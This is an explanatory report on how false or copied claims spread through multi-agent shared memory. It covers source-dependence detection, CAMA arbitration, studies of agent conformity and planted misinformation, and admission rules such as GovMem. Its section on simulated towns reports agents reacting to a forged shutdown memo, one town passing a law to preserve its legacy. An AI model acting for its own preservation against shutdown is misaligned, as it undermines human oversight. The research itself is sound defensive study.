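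To put numbers on this, let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a source is wrong, $n$ the number of possible false values, and $c$ the probability that a copier copies any particular value. Two independent sources give the same false value with probability $\varepsilon^2/n$. If one copies from the other, the probability is $c\varepsilon + (1-c)\varepsilon^2/n$. Dividing the second by the first, and doing the same for shared true values and for disagreements, gives the factor by which each observation changes the odds of copying:

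$$\text{shared true: } 1-c+\frac{c}{1-\varepsilon} \qquad \text{shared false: } 1-c+\frac{cn}{\varepsilon} \qquad \text{different: } 1-c$$

In a test on bookstores, Dong and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, $n$ to 100 and $c$ to 0.8. With these settings, each true value that two stores share multiplies the odds that one copied the other by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.2.

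This creates a circular problem, because we can't find the copiers without knowing which values are false, or the false values without knowing who copied. The basic method, DEPEN, alternates between the two tasks. In the first round it gives A and B a 0.87 probability of being dependent, because they agree on so much. After the first vote identifies their shared values as true, that probability falls to 0.18, while the probabilities for C, D and E stay at 0.97 or higher.

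DEPEN then counts the first source for a value as one vote and reduces the vote of each later source according to how likely it is to have copied from those already counted. It gets four of the five researchers right but gets Carey wrong, because C and its copiers together still give BEA about 1.25 votes, while UC Irvine and AT&T have one each. The extra quarter of a vote arises because DEPEN allows for copiers providing some values themselves. With the same copying rate, the five notes in the PolarDB example would also count for about 1.25 votes against the tester's one, so the stale figure would still win. A version of DEPEN that gives more weight to accurate sources corrects Carey's affiliation.

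Dong and colleagues tested the methods on author lists for 1,263 books from 877 online bookstores, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Simple voting was right for 71, weighing accuracy without looking for copying for 79, DEPEN for 83, and the version of DEPEN that also weighs accuracy for 87. But in simulated data where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighing accuracy alone did worse than simple voting, because copies support one another's claims and so make one another look accurate. An operator who weights agents by their track record could have the same problem if that record is based on how often other agents agreed with them.

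With this method, an operator could tell almost nothing about who copies whom from six notes about PolarDB's speed, and would have to compare the same agents' entries on many other subjects. In the bookstore data, Dong and colleagues looked for dependence between pairs of stores that had at least ten books in common.

### When a shared model looks like copying

The factor of 400 depends on wrong answers being spread evenly over a hundred possibilities. The leaderboard results from Kim, Garg and colleagues showed that the mistakes of agents running on similar models aren't spread this way.

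Suppose two agents are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, but choose the same false value in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the rate on the Helm leaderboard. A shared false value then multiplies the odds of copying by about 7, compared with 400 under the original method. If their errors also tend to fall on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.4, the factor drops below 3. Starting from the 20% prior probability of copying that Dong and colleagues used, one shared mistake raises the probability to 99% under the original method, but only to about 41% with both corrections.

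Dong and colleagues saw part of this problem and described extensions in which a common false value is weaker evidence of copying. To use these with agents, an operator would have to know which mistakes a model makes on its own. The operator could find out by asking the model the same question several times without access to the store. If it still gives the false answer, the store may not be the cause.

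Confusing copying with a shared model error may do little harm in a single vote, because two notes that reflect the same model error should count as less than two full votes anyway. But the remedies differ. Deleting an old report doesn't fix a model's mistake, and an operator who wrongly labels an agent as a copier will also discount the benchmarks that agent ran itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes false consensus caused by agents having the same model from false consensus caused by agents conforming to one another.

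Reading the notes more carefully can't always show where they came from. Liu and colleagues prove that if two histories with different sources could produce exactly the same text, no fixed rule that uses only the text can be right about both. Comparing wording also misses many ordinary copies. In the marketing test, two standard methods for finding exact or near-duplicate text linked none of the texts written from the same brief. Comparing meaning grouped them correctly, but the texts followed templates that made this easier.

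### CAMA: counting sources at the moment of retrieval

In August 2026, Lin and colleagues published Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration (CAMA), a system designed to count sources for each question as it comes in. It retrieves ten entries and then goes through four steps, the last of which can trigger a search for more.

**Assigning entries to slots.** A trained network reads the question and all the retrieved entries together and divides each entry among up to six "evidence slots", each of which stands for one underlying piece of evidence. The share $z_{ij}$ is the fraction of entry $i$ assigned to slot $j$, and each entry's shares add up to 1. If the store has recorded that one entry came from another, the network gives that link extra weight, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that the two entries will share a slot.

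In the PolarDB example, an ideal assignment puts the five notes based on the old report entirely in one slot and the tester's note in another.

**Estimating the number of sources.** CAMA measures how strongly a slot is present by its largest share from any single entry, $e_j = \max_i z_{ij}$. Five notes that belong entirely to one slot therefore give it a presence of 1, the same as one note would. It then divides each presence by the total, $p_j = e_j/\sum_k e_k$, and calculates a Hill number, a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

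$$N_{\text{eff}} = \left(\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Lin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2, which reduces the formula to $1/\sum_j p_j^2$. When two slots are equally present, each $p_j$ is 1/2, so the effective number of sources is $1/(\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{4}) = 2$. Six notes therefore count as two sources, and adding more perfect copies of the old report doesn't change that number.

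The result depends on how accurately the network assigns passages to slots. If it puts 40% of one paraphrase in a third slot, the presences become 1, 1 and 0.4, and the effective number rises to 2.67. Because the formula uses the largest share, each additional copy increases the chance that a mistaken assignment will be counted as part of a source that doesn't exist.

**Weighing the slots.** The effective number measures how varied the evidence is, not which answer it supports. To choose an answer, CAMA uses a language model to score how strongly each entry supports each candidate, from -1 for contradiction to 1 for strong support. CAMA averages the scores within each slot, so five notes that agree get the same average as one. It multiplies that average by the slot's presence and by an estimate of its reliability, which depends on whether the entries report direct observations, how reliable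 their authors have been, and what type of source they came from. It then adds up the results for each candidate and converts the totals into probabilities.

If the old report and the new test have equal reliability, 2,000 and 1,200 both score 0, the same tie as in the Bayesian calculation. If the report instead has a reliability of 0.4 and the test 0.8, then 2,000 scores $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$ and 1,200 scores 0.4. The simplest conversion from scores to probabilities gives 1,200 a probability of 69%.

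Before it answers, CAMA can take up to three further steps to look for missing evidence. The Expand action searches again with a different query, and the Trace action follows the recorded link from an entry to the one it came from. The Stop action returns the current answer, but is available only when the effective number is high enough and one candidate is clearly ahead. After three steps, CAMA must answer even if these conditions aren't met. It learns which action to take through training, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, and a small penalty for each extra search or trace.

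Expand and Trace solve different problems. If the first search returned only the five notes on the old report, Trace could lead back to the report but not to the tester's note, which isn't linked to the report. Finding that note would require a new search with Expand. If the network had instead counted the five notes as three sources, Trace could show that they had the same parent and lower the count.

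### How well CAMA works

Lin and colleagues tested CAMA on modified versions of three benchmarks. The results below used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model and are for MemoryAgentBench, which tests whether agents keep track of facts that change over many exchanges.

The middle columns are the most relevant to false majorities. Correct-minority recovery is the share of questions answered correctly when dependent entries for a wrong answer outnumber independent entries for the right one. Replication sensitivity is the share of answers that change when copies are added. The last column covers questions where the first search missed some relevant independent evidence.

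| System | Correct-minority recovery | Replication sensitivity | Correct when evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 33.5% | 44.8% | 4.9% |
| MADAM-RAG, the best competitor | 60.7% | 15.3% | 14.1% |
| CAMA | 71.2% | 7.8% | 36.2% |
| CAMA without slots | 48.2% | 32.7% | 28.9% |
| CAMA without recorded links in the assignment | 63.4% | 13.8% | 34.2% |
| CAMA without Expand | 66.7% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
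| CAMA without Trace | 64.8% | 15.2% | 27.1% |
| CAMA with a fixed rule for choosing actions | 65.9% | 11.4% | 22.7% |

The slots matter most for resisting false majorities, since removing them lowers recovery by 23 points and makes answers four times as likely to change when copies appear. Expand matters most when evidence is missing. Results were similar with a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, where recovery was 68.1% for CAMA and 31.4% for majority voting.

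The majority-voting baseline seems to have taken a vote among several answers from the model rather than counting entries. It made five model calls per question, and it scored 33.5%, whereas a strict count should almost never recover an outnumbered minority. MADAM-RAG, in which several agents debate the retrieved evidence, is a more demanding comparison. CAMA beat it by 10.5 points on recovery and used about half as many tokens, though CAMA still used more than four times as many as ordinary retrieval.

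A larger limitation is that Lin and colleagues generated the dependent entries for the test by paraphrasing and summarising existing entries, and recorded the source of each one. In a working store, an agent may combine three notes into one, change a figure slightly or leave out the source altogether. They tested CAMA without recorded links in the assignment and, separately, without Trace, but never without both, so the study doesn't show how well CAMA would work in a store with no record of where its entries came from.

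CAMA still failed in 29% of the outnumbered cases. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent may write a wrong conclusion back into the store, where it becomes new support for the same error, but in their tests they scored each answer without writing it back.

### One source, two questions

Lin and colleagues point out that two entries from the same source can be redundant for one question and complementary for another, which is a harder problem for any system that groups entries by source.

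Suppose one note gives the old report's figure of 2,000 queries per second, and another records that the report used a machine with 64 GB of memory. Both notes go back to one measurement, so they should not count as two confirmations of how fast PolarDB is. But if the planner wants to know why the tester got a lower figure, it may need the second note, which a system that keeps only one entry per source could delete.

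Even exact agreement can be redundant as evidence for one claim and useful for another. If five agents read the old report separately and all wrote down 2,000, their notes still contain only one measurement of PolarDB's speed, but they are decent evidence that the report contains that figure and that the first agent didn't misread it.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend grouping entries by source for each claim, keeping all the different facts in each group, and limiting the group's total weight. In their tests, adding three more passages from the same source to a single record raised support for its answer by 3 to 30 points, so the extra content had an effect even without separate records.

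The planner needs to know which facts came from the same source, as well as how many sources there are. Suppose four notes contain two speeds, 2,000 and 1,200, and two machines, one large and one small. If the source that measured 2,000 used the small machine and the source that measured 1,200 used the large one, the results are hard to reconcile. If the machines were the other way round, both results could easily be right. There are two sources in either case, so the planner can't distinguish these cases by counting sources.

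CAMA reassigns entries to slots for each question, so in principle it can group two notes from one report for one question and separate them for another. But its training rewards the network for giving entries with a recorded link similar assignments, which discourages separating them. The extra independent entries in the tests all came from different sources, so the results don't show whether CAMA can recognise two useful facts from the same source.

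## How shared assumptions spread and go unchecked

A team can count the sources behind an answer only if somebody has asked the question. Suppose the researcher saves a note that the customer's data is "probably under a million rows, going by the sample file; I haven't asked". The planner chooses a database for that size, the coder leaves out the code that would split a large table across several machines, and the tester generates a million rows of test data. The tests pass, and the team's report recommends the system for the customer's full dataset, although no agent has asked the customer how much data there is.

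The size of the dataset is an unchecked shared assumption, meaning a claim that several agents act on and none has verified, though each could reasonably think another has. The coder has some reason to think the planner confirmed the size, because the plan makes sense only for a small dataset. The planner has some reason to think the research agent confirmed it, because it has a note from that agent. If the plan had listed the size as an open question, the agents would still have shared the assumption, but none would have had a reason to think it was safe.

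An error is easier to catch when notes disagree. Once the store held both 2,000 and 1,200 queries per second for PolarDB, an agent that retrieved both figures had a reason to look further, even if the notes for one of them formed a false majority. No note contradicts the assumption that the dataset has a million rows. Much of the work that depends on this assumption doesn't mention it, so a search for notes about the dataset's size would miss the coder's program.

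Unlike the researcher's honest guess, a planted claim is meant to make the agents believe something false. Keeping outsiders from writing to the store would not have stopped the guess. A planted claim can still become an unchecked assumption once agents build on it. Many experiments plant one because the experimenters need to know which claim is false.

Adding agents can make it less likely that anyone checks an assumption, because an agent that expects a colleague to have asked has less reason to ask. If each of five agents has an independent 30% chance of asking the customer, the chance that nobody asks is $0.7^5$, or 17%. If relying on colleagues lowers each agent's chance to 5%, the chance that nobody asks rises to 77%, compared with 70% for a single agent that has a 30% chance of asking and no colleagues to rely on.

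### From a guess to a premise

The hedge is usually the easiest part of a note to lose. When a model condenses the researcher's note, it may drop the words about the sample file and the customer because they add nothing about the dataset, leaving "Dataset: under a million rows". *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, points out that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on tests of overall recall.

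No published study appears to have counted hedges before and after agents summarise their notes. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) comes closest, counting phrases that lend a claim authority, such as "studies show". These phrases rose from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words after a model merged and summarised the notes. Shortening the text by 37% while keeping every such phrase would produce the same increase, so the model may not have added any. Summaries can therefore keep the signs of authority while dropping other words, but Liu did not record whether those words included hedges.

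Later agents then treat the summary as settled, which affects what they check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave an agent six one-line notes about a business and let it look up the source records for two of them before it chose among five actions. In one version, a note about a targeted discount reported that the discount had hurt customer retention and prohibited using it again. In the other, neutral text replaced both statements. Across six models, agents looked up that note's source in 66.9% of episodes with the neutral text, but in only 20.1% with the prohibition.

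Nakayashiki found in earlier work that agents mainly check notes that support the plan they already have. A prohibition rules out an option, so an agent that believes the prohibition has little reason to check its source. Neither study establishes that this is why agents don't check the source.

Once agents treat a claim as settled, they base their work on it. The tester took the data size from the plan, so its tests are good evidence that the program works on a million rows, but they can't reveal that the customer has 50 million.

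The team's reports then state the claim more strongly. "Works with the customer's full dataset" combines a real test result with the researcher's guess, and anyone who doubts the sentence will find that a test passed. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle et al., 2026) cites a similar case from digital forensics. Devharsh Trivedi showed language models an examiner's interpretation of files' last-access times, which relied on the unsupported claim that Windows 10 stops updating these times by default. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation, even though they had the knowledge to object.

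### Claims that were once true

An assumption can also go wrong after somebody has checked it, because the system it describes has since changed or because an agent applies it outside its original scope. The researcher's figure of 2,000 queries per second was for datasets of around a million rows, and agents could rely on it for datasets of that size until the vendor replaced that version of PolarDB. If the planner uses the figure for 10 million vectors, it may be wrong even though the database is the same.

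These two errors require different checks. An agent can find out whether the speed has changed by repeating the original benchmark on the new version. If the problem is the size of the dataset, repeating the benchmark will only confirm the old figure. The agent has to compare the benchmark's conditions with those of its own task, which it can't do from a summary that left out "around a million rows".

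Ding and colleagues note that an old entry can override a new observation because nothing marks the entry as expired, and that a months-old summary may take precedence because it matches the query better. A procedure that worked once can cause the same problem when an agent applies it to a situation it no longer fits.

To test a change over time, Nakayashiki added a record on day 68 of the simulated business that lifted the prohibition on the discount, while the agent's note stayed the same. On day 76 the agent chose which two records to look up, and on day 79 a competitor cut its prices again, which made the discount tempting. Looking up the note's source returned both the old record and the new one, so a single look-up was enough to find the correction.

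Agents that chose their own look-ups followed the outdated note in 116 of 150 episodes (77%). They followed the new record in all 32 episodes where they looked up the right source, but in only two of the other 118. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two look-ups with a look-up of the outdated note's source, decisions in line with the new record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The agents readily accepted the correction once they had it. When the prohibition was still in force, the imposed look-up had almost no effect.

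Leaving a warning out of the note did less damage than keeping an outdated one. When the prohibition was still in force but the note didn't mention it, agents chose the discount in only 32 of 150 episodes (21%), probably because they looked up the source much more often. Losing a hedge could do more harm, because it makes a note look more settled, whereas losing a warning makes it look less settled.

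The number of look-ups made a large difference.

| Sources the agent could look up, out of six | Looked up the source of the outdated note | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Agents neglected the prohibition only when checks were scarce, but checks usually will be scarce in a store with thousands of entries. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each note made no measurable difference. Adding a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking notes that state a limit on a possible action raised the number of decisions consistent with the new record from 16 to 150 out of 150. However, the outdated limit in that test always applied to the tempting action. In a store with hundreds of limits, most of them still valid, an agent following the same instruction could easily use its checks on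 the wrong ones.

Ten further models from ten organisations gave a similar result. When Nakayashiki imposed the look-up, their decisions in line with the new record rose from 92 to 247 out of 250. Without it, the models missed the source in anywhere from 12% to 100% of episodes. If five agents each had an independent 12% chance of missing the source, at least one would almost certainly find it. But if all five ran on the model that never looked, they would all miss it.

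Nakayashiki tested only single agents in two business scenarios and wrote both the notes and the records that contradicted them. The experiments therefore measure what happens when a note goes out of date, but not how often this happens.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Agents can also pass on an assumption that no entry states. If an evaluator gives higher scores to longer answers, the answers that reach the store will be longer, and later agents may imitate their length even if they never interact with the evaluator.

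To test this, Liu had an agent write four answers to each of 20 open questions and saved the one scored highest by an evaluator that favored longer answers. A later agent retrieved entries either from this store or from one built with an unbiased evaluator. Liu then measured the distance between the two distributions of scores for the later agent's answers, where 0 means that the choice of store made no difference.

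With an older DeepSeek model and entries kept intact, the distance was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). When a model summarised the entries first, the distance fell to 2.03, presumably because summaries shorten long answers. The effect did not appear in two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran the test on Claude only once.

An evaluator that preferred phrases such as "studies show" had no effect on later agents in any of 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract still lists a distance of 11.45 for this preference, but that figure comes from a single earlier run that Liu could not replicate. The controlled runs don't prove that agents resist such a preference. In some of the runs, the evaluator gave candidate answers about the same score regardless of how many of these phrases they contained, so the store may have contained little bias to pass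 on.

The size of the length effect is also unclear. The paper defines an evaluator's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so the distance could never exceed 1. The answers selected for length averaged 298 words, compared with 290 for the others. The study is modest evidence that one older model imitated what it retrieved, and little reason for an operator with a newer model to expect the same problem.

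### False claims in conversation

Agents on a team often talk to each other as well as read from shared memory, and these conversations can correct a false claim or spread it. Becker and colleagues studied teams in which no agent tried to deceive the others, but some had read a false passage. They tested three open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) on 1,142 questions about common sense, morality and general facts. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant text usually lowered it by at most 6.

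Three agents then debated 395 of these questions for up to five rounds. Before the debate, none, one, two or all of them had read the same false passage. For comparison, Becker and colleagues took a majority vote among three separate answers from the same model, without discussion and with the same number of misinformed answers.

With one misinformed agent out of three, the team stayed fairly accurate, but debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral questions decided by voting, debate was 7 to 12 points worse because the misinformed agent persuaded some of its peers. In a further test with five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started out wrong had the right answer at the end. The majority had outvoted most of them without convincing them. If an outvoted agent then wrote its answer into a shared store, the error would remain there even though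 the team had voted against it.

Discussion did raise accuracy when two or all three agents had read the false passage, by up to 24 points over the silent vote. The gains came mainly with GLM and GPT-OSS, because some agents resisted the passage and could persuade the rest. On the commonsense questions, true information also spread more readily than false. Giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, whereas giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three.

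Even so, a team whose three members had all read the false passage ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it. This condition is the closest to a shared store, where every agent retrieves the same entry and no agent is left to outvote the misinformed. If the agents had private stores and only one held the false entry, the team would be more like the one with a single misinformed member. Losses in ordinary use may be smaller, because the debates used only questions for which GLM and GPT-OSS, two of the three models tested, had both judged the false passage misleading. On the moral and commonsense questions, these passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as the other false passages did.

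Misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed more often and because of the order in which agents spoke. Other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. Misinformed agents were not especially persuasive, since an uninformed agent that disagreed with one switched to its answer no more often than to the answer of any other agent it disagreed with.

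A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting, with no significant loss when the information was true. Adding a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, possibly because the agents had already given their answers.

Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, compared the effects of a conversation and a memory of it. They named collective misremembering by agents after the Mandela effect, many people's mistaken belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a group of scripted agents had agreed on a wrong answer and supported it with invented details. In one condition, the model answered with the whole conversation in its context. In another, it answered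 in a new session with only the system's short summary of the conversation's conclusions.

The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, for five of the models.

| Model | Straight after the conversation | With only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

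The summary did less damage than the conversation in 12 of the 13 models, with Llama 3.1 8B as the exception. The error weakened but persisted in most models, and it almost disappeared in GPT-5. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to memory decay. A simpler explanation is that the summary left out most of the invented details and didn't show one agent after another agreeing.

Groups whose agents had roles, such as an expert who endorses the claim or a doubter who comes to accept it, had a stronger immediate effect on most models. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the share of correct answers lost rose from 15.5% to 35.2%. The paper's figures for these groups after a summary are inconsistent. For GPT-5, the reported loss of 1.67% implies an overall error rate of at most 19%, but the paper lists 39%.

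Training a model to resist the group can introduce new errors. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama only on examples of resisting false claims, it gave up 38.5% of its originally correct answers in conversations where the other agents were right. Adding training examples of accepting good advice reduced this to 1.1%.

### A forged memo in simulated towns

In the studies above, researchers ask agents about the false claim almost directly. Emergence AI, a New York start-up, ran an experiment that gave agents more freedom to decide whether to look into a claim. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes the experiment, which started on 29 June 2026 with eight simulated towns of ten agents each. In seven towns all the agents ran on one model, and in the eighth the models were mixed.

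On the tenth day the researchers sent the agents a forged memo in the name of the town hall. According to the memo, human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI systems, including the town itself. One town had already collapsed, so seven received the memo. Inc. Russia reports that agents in none of the seven checked the claim before acting. Techno-Science reports only that some agents in each affected town acted or published before verifying it.

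Seventy-eight minutes after the memo appeared, the town running on Gemini passed a law to preserve its legacy. Several agents in the DeepSeek town checked the memo and published a refutation after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude town publicly refuted the memo only after two days, and by then its agents had built further work around the threat.

Although the memo was planted, what followed resembles an unchecked shared assumption. Ten agents had the same apparently official notice, and each could assume that another was looking into it. The experiment can't show how much their memories contributed, because the agents also talked to each other, read a common notice board and received the memo directly. The evidence comes from press accounts of a company's own test, which had no comparison town without shared memory.

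### Separating memory from conversation

The clearest evidence for the effects of memory itself comes from Nakayashiki and Liu, because their agents did not talk to each other. A note worded as settled can make an agent less likely to check the note's source, and stored answers can pass on a preference for long answers, at least in one older model. Nakayashiki's agents received the notes as text in their contexts, so the same sentence in an instruction file might have had the same effect.

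Xu and colleagues' immediate results reflect conformity, since the model answered right after several agents had agreed on a falsehood. Becker and colleagues' results combine the effects of a false passage and discussion, but their silent votes separate the two. The passage caused most of the harm. Discussion made things somewhat worse on some questions when one agent was misinformed, and often helped when most were. None of the debates involved a lasting memory store.

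All of these effects, including those in the towns, come from constructed tasks in which the researchers chose the falsehood and its timing. None of the studies tracked an honest guess as it was summarized, used in other agents' work and saved back to the store as a finding. Most also presented the agent with the false claim or a question about it. The coder in the opening example is writing a program and has no reason to think about the customer's data, so the experiments may overestimate how often agents notice such a claim.

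The number of agents a memory reaches may matter more than how strongly it affects each one. GPT-4o gave up 46% of its correct answers straight after the conversation and 37% when it had only the summary. A model retains nothing between sessions, so any agent on the same model that retrieves the summary should respond in much the same way. If one agent takes part in the conversation and ten others later read the summary from a shared store, then for each question GPT-4o would have answered correctly, the first agent gives an average of 0.46 wrong answers and the other ten give 3.7 in total.

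## Deciding what may enter shared memory

A false note in a shared store can mislead every agent that retrieves it, so operators can set a rule that decides whether a claim submitted by an agent becomes an entry. This decision is called admission, or promotion in some papers, though *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) uses "admission" for choosing which stored entries go into an agent's context.

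An admission rule can admit a false claim, which later agents may repeat, or reject a true one, which later agents then have to rediscover or do without. Admitting nothing avoids the first error and admitting everything avoids the second, so a low rate for one error means little without the rate for the other.

Adding everything to memory can be worse than adding nothing. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, each working alone. Each started with 100 to 180 examples and worked through more than a thousand tasks, saving some of its own results as further examples.

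| What the agent saved | Questions on medical records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only correct results | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents imitated the examples they retrieved, including the wrong ones. Saving only the results that a model approved nearly doubled accuracy on the medical questions, but on the driving task the agent would still have done better to save nothing. The last row shows what an excellent filter could achieve. Xiong and colleagues present it as human review, but they simulated the reviewer by comparing each result with the known right answer, which an operator doesn't normally have.

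### What a rule can look at

Suppose the tester's figure of 1,200 queries per second for PolarDB is correct, and the figure of 2,000 in the five notes based on the old report is out of date. Four simple rules would treat the two claims as follows.

| Rule | "2,000 queries per second" | "1,200 queries per second" |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | Admits | Admits |
| Admit what most notes support | Admits, by five notes to one | Refuses |
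| Merge copies, then require two sources | Refuses, because there is one source | Refuses, because there is one source |
| Require an official source | Admits, if the vendor published the report | Refuses, because the source is an agent's own test |

None of the four gets both claims right. An operator can instead have a language model judge each claim, or send claims to a person. Either could notice that the report is about an old version of the database, but a model's judgments vary and a person's time is expensive.

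What the model judges also matters. The system in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) combines simple rule-based features of a candidate with a model's estimate of how useful it will be. Zhang and Li (2026) object in *ConsistencyGate* that estimating usefulness doesn't detect errors. If a conversation states that Alice graduated in 2012 and an agent writes down 2015, the wrong year is just as new and relevant as the right one.

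Their own gate shows a model the source text and the candidate fact and asks it five times to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text supports the fact. The gate admits the fact if the average score is at least 0.7. In the tests, half of the candidates had one wrong detail. On short synthetic texts, the gate admitted every correct fact, and only 1.2% of what it admitted was wrong.

The gate did much worse on real conversations. In one set, with 50 correct and 50 altered facts, it admitted only 58% of the correct facts, and 34% of all the facts it admitted were wrong, which implies that it let in about 15 of the altered ones. In another set it admitted 93% of the correct facts, but also more than half of the altered ones. Zhang and Li had put the correct facts into the store beforehand, so the gate could compare each candidate with the right answer.

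The gate also can't detect errors in the source. It would admit all five notes about PolarDB's old speed, because the report they cite does contain that figure.

### GovMem: promote, reject or review

*When Not to Write Memory* introduced GovMem in July 2026 for stores where agents' notes may depend on one another. GovMem gathers similar observations from the agents' logs into one candidate claim and records where each one came from. To estimate how much independent support the claim has, it groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event. It then searches for counterevidence and checks whether the claim applies to the situations where agents would use it. Finally, it promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

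GovMem should find that the five notes on PolarDB share one source, that a test contradicts their claim, and that the software version is outdated. These would be good reasons not to admit the claim automatically.

In this study, the false-promotion rate is the share of admitted claims that were unsafe to admit automatically. A claim is safe only if the evidence supports it, that support is independent or verified, its scope is clear, there is no strong counterexample, and it wouldn't mislead a future agent. A true claim can therefore be unsafe, for example because its scope is unclear.

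The synthetic test mixed well-supported claims with copied, outdated, malicious and misapplied ones. A rule that admitted any claim the agents had repeated often enough had a false-promotion rate of 0.597, and a rule that counted distinct sources did slightly worse, at 0.625. GovMem lowered the rate to 0.040 while admitting 96% of the safe claims and sending 15% of all candidates to review. This is good evidence that GovMem's logic works when the dependencies between notes are known, but the generated data contained the signals that GovMem looks for.

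GovMem's developers then had people label 120 candidates from their own project's records (79 logs and some reports). The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published, which imply that 67 of the candidates were safe.

| Rule | Admitted | Unsafe among those admitted | Safe claims admitted, out of 67 | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit repeated claims | 120 | 53 (44.2%) | 67 | 0 |
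| Check source and scope | 105 | 39 (37.1%) | 66 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 65 | 45 |
| Review every correlated claim | 61 | 2 (3.3%) | 59 | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 (3.2%) | 30 | 83 |

GovMem had a false-promotion rate of 0.032, compared with 0.371 for checking source and scope. But it sent 69% of the candidates to review and directly admitted only 30 of the 67 safe claims, a recall of 0.448. The evidence is also limited. On the 35 candidates that the developers set aside for testing, GovMem's false-promotion rate was 0.111, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.375.

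A much simpler rule did about as well as GovMem. It sends every claim without independent support to review, and checks the source and scope of the rest. It admitted one more unsafe claim but nearly twice as many safe ones. GovMem sent 83 claims to reviewers, 37 of them safe, while the simpler rule sent 59, eight of them safe. *When Not to Write Memory* acknowledges that GovMem doesn't outperform this rule, and recommends GovMem mainly to operators who need detailed records of why each claim was admitted or held back.

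GovMem did badly on logs from two outside coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Reviewers examined 133 candidates: 72 that GovMem's rule had admitted, 11 that had passed a stricter verification check, and 50 borderline cases. They judged none safe to admit automatically, rejecting 114 and leaving 19 for further review. All 11 that had passed the stricter check were rejected. Their apparent evidence was mostly routine output from testing software, warnings, file listings or an agent's account of its own debugging.

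The developers had picked the 72 because they already looked suspicious, so zero out of 133 isn't an estimate of the rate among ordinary candidates. Two reviewers also agreed on the label in only 59% of cases, although they never both considered a candidate safe. Many of the rejected claims had nothing to do with copying. An agent's description of what it tried while fixing one bug may be accurate but of little use to an agent working on another.

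### Two meanings of "false promotion"

The Correlated Promotion Benchmark (CPB), which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, has a static part, which tests rules on a fixed set of claims, and a live part, in which a team of agents uses a shared store. The static part reports a false-promotion rate too, but it is a different quantity from GovMem's:

$$\text{GovMem: } \frac{\text{wrongly admitted}}{\text{all admitted}} \qquad\qquad \text{CPB: } \frac{\text{wrongly admitted}}{\text{all that the rule should have withheld}}$$

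The difference is large enough to reverse a comparison between judges. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0.097 in the GovMem study, and Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 0.077 in CPB. CPB's other figures imply that about 246 of its 400 test claims should have been withheld and that Claude admitted about 88 claims, 19 of them wrongly, so both rates can be calculated for both judges.

| Judge | GovMem's definition | CPB's definition |
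|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, on GovMem's claims | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5, on CPB's claims | 19 of 88 (about 22%) | 19 of 246 (7.7%) |

GPT-5.5 looks better by GovMem's definition, and Claude looks better by CPB's. Neither comparison shows which model is the better judge, because GovMem and CPB used different claims and standards. In CPB's static part, a rule should admit a claim only if at least two independent sources support it, so admitting a true claim from a single source counts as an error.

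GovMem's definition suits an operator who wants to know how far to trust an entry in the store, but the rate it gives depends on what share of the agents' submissions are false. If a rule admits 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, 8% of stored entries will be false when a fifth of the candidates are false, and 57% when four fifths are. Under a definition like CPB's, the rule's rate is 30% in both cases.

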